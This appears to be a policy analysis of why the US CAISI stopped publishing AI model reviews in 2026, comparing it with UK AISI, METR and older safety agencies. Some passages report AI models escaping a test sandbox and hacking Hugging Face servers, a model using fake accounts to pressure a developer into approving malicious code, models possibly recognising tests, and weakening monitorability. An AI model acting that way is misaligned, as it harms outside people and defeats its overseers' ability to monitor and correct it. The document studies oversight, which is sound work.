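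A complete list of CAISI's evaluations would show whether the published record favours American developers, provided it gave each developer's country, whether the weights were open, whether the testers found a serious problem, and whether a report appeared. If CAISI had found serious problems in both Chinese and American open-weight models but published only the Chinese ones, neither confidentiality agreements nor company secrets could explain the difference. If it had found no such problems in American open-weight models, or had hardly tested any, the question would be what CAISI chooses to test rather than what it publishes.

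The government could release much of that list without revealing how any attack works. CAISI could already run an easier, partial test without anyone's permission by publishing a report on gpt-oss with the same headings, settings and prominence as its report on GLM-5.2.

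## Why publication stopped in June 2026

In June 2026 Trump administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. The instruction is not public. It came during a dispute over who would control the government's AI testing, and the order of events suggests motives besides promoting American AI. If officials did give the instruction to promote American AI, it would be the clearest evidence for the mandate's critics.

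### April and May

In April the White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director after four days. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) later withdrew a statement that Burns would leave CAISI, so Burns may have lost the post but stayed on the staff. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the office. According to the news report that Reuters relayed, they were Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

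The White House was also considering a different tester, the Pentagon. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for it to lead safety tests of AI models used by federal, state and local governments. Cairncross's office had just held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the security risks of advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

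The next day, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's three new testing agreements on a web page that it removed later in May. According to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, the link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's site. The deletion hid little, since the press had already reported the agreements. Outsiders could not tell whether someone had ordered the deletion or made a mistake.

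### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to:

- develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model";
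- design a voluntary framework through which developers could find out whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, CISA's director and other defence officials, but need not consult the Commerce Department. The agencies did have to consult Commerce, through NIST's director, on the overall design. The order does not mention CAISI, although the office was already testing leading developers' models for cyberattack abilities. Under the order's terms, none of this authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, so the new testers have no formal power to block a release.

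On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated the report and described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see. Nothing in the order requires CAISI to stop publishing, so the pause must have come from a separate instruction.

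### What stopped and what continued

CAISI still released two model reports in July, and other work connected with the office came out in the autumn. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers a test for helping government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI. Later accounts made the halt sound more complete. Transformer wrote that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and in November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the office "has stopped publishing its research".

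| Date in 2026 | What came out | Type of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Report on a Chinese model |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Report on a Chinese model |
| 28 October | DualChem | Benchmark published by a partner company, Scale |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | Testing methods |

CAISI still publishes some research. Its reports on particular models seem to have stopped, but only after 23 July. No later one appears to have come out by early December.

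Even that gap, which has lasted about 19 weeks, would not prove that anyone had ordered a halt. CAISI also published no model report for at least 17 weeks between its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking and its 1 May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and nobody has reported a halt in that earlier period. The evidence for an order is therefore the press reporting, much of which goes back to one article in the Journal, which Budd and Khanna both cite in their letters and Gizmodo relays. The story is probably true, because the White House had months to deny it and did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI in November.

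It isn't clear how CAISI came to publish two reports during a pause. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, approved these two reports individually, or lifted the pause in July and reimposed it later. The reported reason for the pause doesn't fit the dates well. The order's 60 days ended on 1 August, so if CAISI had to stop publishing only while officials put the order into effect, it should have published nothing in July and resumed in the autumn. Instead, it published model reports in July and none in the autumn.

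### A new acting head and a secret framework

Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, left between the two July reports. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported on 21 July that Fall had resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. The opening paragraphs of Khanna's letter also describe the departure as a resignation, but one of the letter's questions cites public reporting that the White House ousted Fall. His departure did not immediately stop publication, since the Kimi K3 report came out two days after Bennet's article.

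Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that on 3 August the White House said the voluntary framework was complete, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, White House staff went over the framework with industry. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which left other companies, researchers and American allies to guess what it contained.

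Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed Freedom of Information Act requests on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the criteria for granting access to advanced models. It does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argues that without the rules, the public cannot tell whether decisions rest on security or on "undue influence, favoritism, or other concerning criteria".

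The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month the two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit. Despite the agreement, the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House emerged in October. They would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross there, according to a report that Reuters relayed. By 8 November, the Associated Press was describing a looser arrangement in which CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director.

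### Security after Mythos

The reported pause in publication came a week after an order that put classified tests under the NSA's direction, which suggests a security motive. Mythos had alarmed an administration that, Axios wrote in May, had "once shrugged off" AI safety measures. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, read the June order as an attempt by an administration that dislikes regulation to address national security risks from AI that it recognized it could not ignore.

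A temporary pause would also have made practical sense. Suppose CAISI had kept publishing cyber scores while the NSA was choosing its secret threshold. Anyone who later learned which models the government treated as covered could have used the published scores to estimate the threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid review could then have trained its next model to score just below it.

Security can even explain why CAISI published reports on Chinese models. GLM-5.2's weights were already public and Kimi K3's were due within days, so withholding the results would not have stopped anyone from measuring the models' abilities. But an adversary could use results from unreleased American models to learn which new attacks to prepare for.

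But both July reports also included cyber scores for American models, and the GLM-5.2 report named Mythos Preview. If officials were trying to keep American cyber abilities secret, these reports worked against that aim. UK AISI was also publishing cyber results that month, and said it planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once its weights were released. Britain had much the same reasons for caution, so it is harder to believe that security required a general halt.

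The order's classified benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so they don't justify withholding findings on Chinese propaganda or a model's price, or keeping an unclassified framework from the public.

In its complaint, Protect Democracy gives an example of how much detail is safe to publish. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. The example suggests that officials could have edited sensitive details out of CAISI's reports instead of stopping them, although explaining a past attack is safer than announcing what an unreleased model could do.

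### Protection for American companies

An official who wanted to protect American developers would also have allowed reports on Chinese models and held back those on American ones. Such an official would have had plenty of encouragement. The order lists "global AI dominance" among its aims. According to Protect Democracy, two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing stock market offerings that could be among the largest in history, so a damaging government report would have been unusually costly. Lutnick used the Kimi K3 report to announce that the United States still led. In September, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will monitor them.

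This explanation is doubtful because CAISI had published no evaluation report on an American model since late 2024. If officials wanted to spare American companies embarrassment, they had very little to stop. Judging by the public record, the reports most obviously at risk in June were those on Chinese models, and nearly all of CAISI's earlier reports on Chinese models had put American models ahead. A promoter of American AI would have wanted more of them. An order to stop could have blocked an unflattering report on an American model that CAISI was preparing, but no source mentions such a report.

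Senator Budd's letter of 26 June shows why someone committed to promotion could oppose the halt. He argued that publishing findings helps future researchers and strengthens the American network of AI developers and benchmark makers. He accepted that the NSA had a role in security and wanted it to work with CAISI. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presents renewed publication as a way to maintain the country's competitive edge.

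Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, so he evidently thought the decision lay with the White House. Three weeks later CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment, which made the kind of comparison with Chinese models that Budd had praised, though no evidence shows that his letter caused the release. His argument is weaker as a defence of openness in general, because it gives officials a good reason to publish a report showing that America leads but less reason to publish one showing that an American model helps people build weapons. His point about helping researchers, however, applies to both reports.

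Congressman Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, raised a different problem in his letter to Lutnick on 13 August. He cited reporting that CAISI had dropped findings on party propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations, although the AI Action Plan had requested them. He thought this left a serious gap because Chinese models were improving quickly and the editor of the party's main journal had described AI as an "action tool".

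Those findings had embarrassed DeepSeek in 2025. If CAISI simply wanted to help American companies, we would expect it to publish more of them, so their disappearance is evidence against that motive, though not strong evidence. The testers assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its release, and the way Moonshot hosted it limited them to a selection of cyber tests, so that report may lack propaganda results because they had too little time and access. The omission from the broader GLM-5.2 assessment is better evidence. CAISI may simply have decided that cyberattack mattered more. Khanna asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda and gave it until 1 September to answer.

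American developers do not seem to have wanted CAISI to publish less either. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. Three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that took two Anthropic models offline, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of protecting American AI companies.

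### Control by political superiors

Some critics think the events of 2026 revealed a problem that rewriting the mandate would not solve, because a tester's independence from its political superiors matters more than the wording of its instructions. No statute stops CAISI's superiors from replacing its director, taking down its announcements or holding its reports without giving a public reason, and they could do the same to an office whose only official duty was safety.

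The timing is the best argument for this position. CAISI had the same promotion mandate from June 2025 onwards and published three model reports under it before anyone reported a halt, so the mandate cannot by itself explain why publication stopped in June 2026. But the White House's role had changed by then. Lutnick had invited two of its officials to help run CAISI, and the president had put other agencies in charge of classified testing.

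Political control also explains why the treatment of companies looks uneven. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of making companies compete with one another for favourable treatment, and of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. If that is right, the greater danger is that CAISI's findings will depend on which companies the administration favours at the time, rather than always being biased towards American models.

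Defenders of political control can answer that elected officials should decide what the government reveals about dangerous technology. A NIST scientist may know how well a model writes exploits but not which foreign agency is trying to use them. Few people would let a testing office publish whatever it liked about weapons. But the office's superiors could keep the power to withhold reports and still have to follow rules, such as recording each decision and giving a reason that Congress could check.

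Critics of the mandate reply that the promotional duties Lutnick gave CAISI are also orders from a political superior, and that they apply every day without further instruction from the White House. If an analyst drops an awkward comparison because of the mandate, there is no specific order for a journalist to uncover. Political interference is therefore easier to document than the mandate's effect, even if the mandate does as much harm. Independence would not remove that effect. If Congress gave CAISI's director a secure term but kept the promotional duties, the director could more freely resist a White House order but would still be instructed to advance American AI.

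Some people expect a move closer to the White House to bring CAISI prominence and money, which would matter a good deal to an office with no enforcement power. CAISI had only a marginal part in the decision to take Anthropic's models offline. A tester who reports directly to Kratsios or Cairncross might be able to get a finding within hours to the people who can act on it. In an emergency, that could do more good than a public report three months later.

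The benefit depends on officials wanting to hear the finding. A published report also reaches people those officials would rather not inform, including opponents in Congress and the customers of a company they favour. CAISI could in principle have both a position close to the president and a right to publish, but since April it has moved closer to the president without gaining that right. Based on the Associated Press's figure, its annual allocation had not grown as of November either.

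### The likeliest explanation

Political control fits the evidence best, although security concerns are the most likely reason for the original pause. The White House had been increasingly involved in CAISI's affairs since April, and it kept the framework private after saying the framework was unclassified. Security concerns explain why officials acted a week after the June order, but not everything they withheld. Protecting American industry is the weakest explanation for the June instruction, which mainly put at risk reports that made American models look good. That motive may have influenced which reports officials approved in July.

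Political control has a weakness as an explanation because it is compatible with almost any pattern of publication. Officials who control an office can stop it from publishing, let it publish, or change their minds. Most of the support for this explanation comes from evidence about who was making the decisions, and it explains little about why they made them. A security official and a promoter of American AI could both have used the same control.

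A few documents could separate the motives:

- The June instruction would show who gave it, what reason they offered, and whether it covered all models or only American ones.
- The approval records for the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports would show whether CAISI needed permission, and whether anyone removed propaganda results or figures on American models.
- A list of reports that were ready or nearly ready in June would show what the pause actually held back. Unpublished reports on serious flaws in American models, with no security objection in the file, would be strong evidence of industry protection.

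Protect Democracy's lawsuit is unlikely to produce most of these. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) and the parallel requests sought records about the framework and related programmes, and the four offices the group sued do not include NIST. Khanna came closer with the first of his four questions, which asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the deleted web page and the block on CAISI's reports.

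## Can a tester keep access without a promotion mandate?

Developers have given deep access to UK AISI and to METR, an American non-profit, although neither has orders to promote AI. Both depend on the consent of the same companies as CAISI. Defenders of CAISI's mandate argue that developers open their unreleased models to an office they trust to be on their side. If they are right, testers without such a mandate should see less, so the access given to UK AISI and METR is hard to reconcile with the claim that a promotional mission is necessary. It is less clear what developers want from testers instead.

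### How different Britain's institute is

UK AISI's founding document, from November 2023, gave it the aim of preventing rapid and unexpected advances in AI from surprising Britain and humanity. This is a warning function and includes nothing like CAISI's duties to oppose foreign regulation and dominate international standards. But the institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. In the title of that announcement, which Araujo and colleagues cite, the government described the money as help for Britain to "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI.

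The institute also belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a ministry that works to expand the technology sector. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge, renamed it the AI Security Institute and presented the change as part of the government's plan for economic growth. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Its July 2025 agreement with OpenAI covered closer technical work with the institute and possible investment in data centres.

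UK AISI is best described as a tester without a promotion mandate inside a ministry that has one, so comparing it with CAISI does not isolate the effect of a mandate. A minister who hopes that OpenAI will build a data centre has a reason to prefer quiet reports about OpenAI's models, and the company knows it. Britain does, however, have less of a national industry to protect than the United States, since Google DeepMind is the only leading developer headquartered there.

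Developers started to cooperate with the British institute before its turn toward promotion, so that turn can't explain why they started. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let the institute test their models before release. By the end of that year the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with its American counterpart. Its mission had not changed in between, and the renaming and the two company agreements came later.

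Some of Britain's early access may have come through the American office. That office already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic by then, and it has a memorandum of understanding with UK AISI on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer. But the American office had no promotion mandate in 2024 either.

### What UK AISI publishes

OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI early versions of their safeguards and considerable engineering time, and the institute was still reporting results from unreleased models in December 2026. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-deployment testing showed several of the properties that let people monitor AI agents getting weaker. The title is unflattering to developers, although it names no company.

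The institute has published worse news about a named model. While UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cyberattacks, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). The institute published an incident report, which must also have been uncomfortable for its own staff, because their test had let the model reach someone outside it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), Anthropic links to that report and promises a separate analysis of the transcripts.

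By late October, Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation was better training. The other, less flattering to Anthropic, was that the newer models could tell they were being tested. CAISI has published no comparable disagreement with an American developer since June 2025.

No statute protects UK AISI's independence from its own government, so ministers could hold back a report, much as American officials reportedly did in June 2026. It is harder to tell how much say developers have over the text of its reports. METR's recent reports on Anthropic open by stating what the company could remove and whether it did, but UK AISI's December page on monitoring opens without such a statement.

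### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has about 35 employees and no official mission from any government. It takes no money from the developers it examines, but it accepts free use of their models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents working inside a developer might act against it. The companies let METR test internal models and read the reasoning those models wrote as they worked, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary. Each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR published.

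METR's best-known criticism concerns Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. Part of that report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

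For this review, METR saw only the internal version of the Risk Report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made small wording changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

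Readers of the public Risk Report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. METR could correct that impression without printing the examples, because it only had to tell readers that the missing evidence made the monitoring look worse.

Similarly, Anthropic wrote in public that AI's speed-up of its research was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

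The table shows the basis for four of METR's verdicts on Anthropic. The May and November reviews concern automated research, the possibility that models take over the work of developing AI or other technologies.

| Published | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full and redacted drafts of a report on sabotage by Anthropic's models, with other material | Agreed that the risk was very low |
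| May 2026 | The section on automated research in the February Risk Report, with extra non-public material | Agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence did not establish it |
| 20 October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Agreed that misalignment risk was probably low, but found the case for it far from adequate |
| 5 November 2026 | The private Risk Report, internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Agreed that the risk from automated research was low, but found it plausible that models had crossed an early-warning threshold |

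### Access after criticism

The review of 20 October is weaker evidence than it looks that a tester can criticise its host and keep its access. Anthropic had announced five days earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access", so that decision can't show how the company reacted to the criticism. But Anthropic commented on the review before publication, and may well have known about the criticism when it made the announcement.

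METR's May review is a better test. METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, supported the conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published a second review covering the changes it expected.

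Three months later, METR had staff inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Under the October arrangement, six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). At this company, a critical report did not end access, and much wider access followed. The project also ran for nine days after the October review came out, but that is too short to prove much.

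METR's access grew faster than the amount it could publish. The lightly informed review of 20 October was published without redactions. The eleven-week project led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. The published report still included METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers have to take much of the evidence for this estimate on trust.

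Cotra (2026) had objected to this kind of arrangement in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so an outside evaluator cannot simply check a company's claims against a standard, as an auditor checks accounts. Standards will only develop if other researchers can see the evidence and dispute it.

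Anthropic had at least agreed that METR could disclose the existence of any redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR did so, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers of its report know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. CAISI doesn't publish even a list of the models it has tested. A government tester could ask developers for the same term without asking them to reveal any secrets.

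### Friendship in place of a mandate

METR may not need a promotional mission, because it is already close to the people it examines. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR also gets free use of models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at RAND, a research organisation, that was funded by Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main backers hold Anthropic shares. Its former head Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first risk report that METR reviewed.

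Gyges also complains that METR is far too small to watch a company with thousands of employees, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR's staff know Anthropic can do this, so they have a reason to go easy on the company.

METR's October review, which came a month after Gyges wrote, is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR won't criticise Anthropic. But readers still can't tell whether METR softened or left out other criticisms to avoid conflict, and the same problem exists with CAISI. The complaint about authority also stands, because Anthropic is as free to ignore METR's findings as CAISI's.

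If personal ties did help METR get access, the defenders of partnership are partly right, because developers give access to people they trust. But in that case the trust came from acquaintance and a record of careful work, and METR didn't need a promotion mandate from any government to gain it.

### Other reasons to let a tester in

Every one of these arrangements that is described in any detail involves confidentiality. Each developer in METR's pilot approved the non-public evidence, and Anthropic had redaction rights in both October and November. Keeping a developer's secrets also depends on the tester's security. At the end of August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers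 got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

A government body with intelligence connections should find it easier to reassure a developer on this point. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. CAISI can test in classified settings, so it has some of the same advantage. Such credentials may help but aren't required, since METR has gained deeper access at Anthropic without government backing.

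Skill helps a tester keep access because the developer gets something useful in return. UK AISI has far more money and staff than CAISI, and recent system cards credit it with finding flaws. Even preparing for a competent outsider can be useful. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If it hadn't been preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic might have overlooked the fourth case for longer.

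Developers also want a tester that outsiders will believe. Anthropic says it works with evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors. It therefore shows the evidence to a third party, which reports its conclusions. Anthropic lists independence among the things an evaluator needs and specifies that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. The company is describing its own motives, so its account deserves some discount, but the reasoning is sound. A reviewer that nobody believes is no use for this purpose, and orders to promote American AI would make a reviewer harder to believe.

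The prospect of compulsory rules is the hardest cause to isolate. METR cannot regulate anyone, but a company that has let METR in can tell legislators that oversight already exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, so there was some pressure when access widened in 2026. That pressure was less obvious in October 2025, when Anthropic published METR's first review as practice for obligations under its own safety policy.

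Developers kept sharing unreleased models with UK AISI, although its findings could plausibly end up in rules that bind them. Transformer describes the institute's work as feeding into regulatory regimes, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. This record counts against the partnership-side argument by Araujo and colleagues that developers would be more open with a tester that left regulation to others.

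A promotion mandate could still matter to developers who don't want a respected critic. The best remaining evidence for this is that Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, but neither was among the four companies in METR's pilot. Perhaps they prefer an office whose job is to be industry's point of contact. But this evidence is weak, because they may equally have cared about government contracts, and METR may not have asked them to take part.

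A tester doesn't seem to need a promotion mandate for access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Confidentiality seems nearly essential with any developer. Skill and credibility make it worthwhile for a developer to grant access, and fear of regulation probably strengthens the case for it within the company, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

### What losing access would show

The closest case to retaliation in this record involves UK AISI. eWeek reported that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing in September 2026. The institute's incident report on Mythos 5 was already public by 9 September. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with innocent explanations. Anthropic may have been short of time, worried about testing a new Mythos where an older one had reached a real person, or cautious about showing the model to a foreign government after the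 American export controls of June.

A single exclusion is only limited evidence of retaliation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer that doesn't retaliate leaves a tester out of one release in ten, and a developer that punishes criticism leaves it out of one in two. Someone who initially thought retaliation was 20% likely should raise that to about 56% after one exclusion, then lower it to about 41% if the tester is back for the next release. A run of exclusions after a harsh report would be much stronger evidence, especially if the tester had rarely missed a release before.

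Proof that a developer had retaliated against a tester would show that the developer dislikes bad publicity, but not that testers need a promotion mandate. Advance notice and time for repairs might address the developer's concern. Stronger evidence for a mandate would be a developer dropping a neutral tester after a harsh report but keeping a promotional one that had published an equally harsh report. Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit that pattern, because it shut UK AISI out of one model in September 2026 and widened METR's access in October, and neither tester has a mandate to promote AI.

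It would help to know whether CAISI tested Mythos 5.1 before release. If it did, its promotion mandate might explain that access, but so might its being American. The best test would be how a developer reacts to a harsh CAISI report on one of its own models, but CAISI has not yet published such a report.

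## What older agencies show about promotion, policing and advice without force

Developers have dealt with METR and UK AISI for only a few years, but older safety bodies have records going back decades, and people on every side of the argument about CAISI cite them. The relevance of an older case depends mainly on whether the body had a promotion mandate and whether it had enforcement power. The best-known warnings come from bodies with both, so they are weak evidence of how a promotion mandate affects a tester that can only publish and advise.

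| Body | Promotion mandate? | Enforcement power? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, until 1975 | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Aviation Administration, until 1996 | Yes | Yes |
| National Transportation Safety Board | No | Can compel evidence, but not safety changes |
| National Bureau of Standards, in 1953 | No | No |
| Agriculture Department, as a source of dietary advice | Yes | No |
| Government crash-test ratings | No | No, but the same agency sets binding standards |
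| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | No, but the industry funds it | No, but a regulator oversees the same plants |
| CAISI | Yes | No |

### Regulators that also promoted

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed nuclear plants and also had the job of persuading companies to build them. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complex design than the ones engineers knew well, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts thought there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners granted a construction permit anyway, by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. The chairman had already told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's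 official history, *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*, concludes that the AEC's ambition to promote private nuclear power could influence its judgment on safety.

CAISI can't make that mistake because it issues no permits. But the AEC also withheld findings, which any agency can do. It refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC only if the committee kept it confidential. In 1957 Congress required the AEC to publish such reports. The AEC disliked the rule but accepted it because it was part of a bill the agency badly wanted, which would insure reactor owners.

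In late 1970 and early 1971, the AEC got worrying results from small-scale tests of emergency cooling. About 90% of the emergency water never reached the core because it flowed out through the break that had drained the model reactor. The model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and Congress while its staff worked on a response. Utilities wanted faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support breeder reactors. The agency had also moved money from safety research on existing reactors to breeder development. A testing body without enforcement power could also neglect or hide safety research. However, the AEC was partly protecting its own licensing from delay, which CAISI doesn't have to worry about.

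On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, and two new agencies took over its work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One developed energy technology and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulated nuclear plants. Both critics of the AEC and people who thought licensing was too slow had wanted this change. The NRC history says the split made safety decisions harder to override for the sake of development, but doesn't claim that it prevented accidents. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down four years after the new agencies took over.

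The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had both jobs. After ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida in May 1996, critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts that Congress removed the language about promoting aviation from the agency's governing law that October. The law still requires the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, so Congress narrowed the mandate rather than ending it. The agency also stayed close to manufacturers, letting Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

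### The board that could only advise

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It can't ground an aircraft, fine an airline or make anyone take its advice. Congress created it in 1966 as an independent board but put it inside the new Transportation Department, which was to handle its budget and personnel. That department also contained the FAA, and the board might have to blame the FAA's rules or air traffic controllers for a crash.

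Under this arrangement, officials repeatedly put pressure on the National Transportation Safety Board, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974). In October 1970 the FAA's two most senior officials asked the board to let them revise accident reports before publication. They were unhappy with an unreleased report that held the FAA partly responsible for a mid-air collision that killed more than 80 people. The board refused. White House aides later pushed out the board's executive director and installed a political appointee with no aviation safety experience, who told staff that the board was not independent. In spring 1973 a Transportation Department official warned that the administration might discipline the board's Republican members if its annual report contained unwelcome statements.

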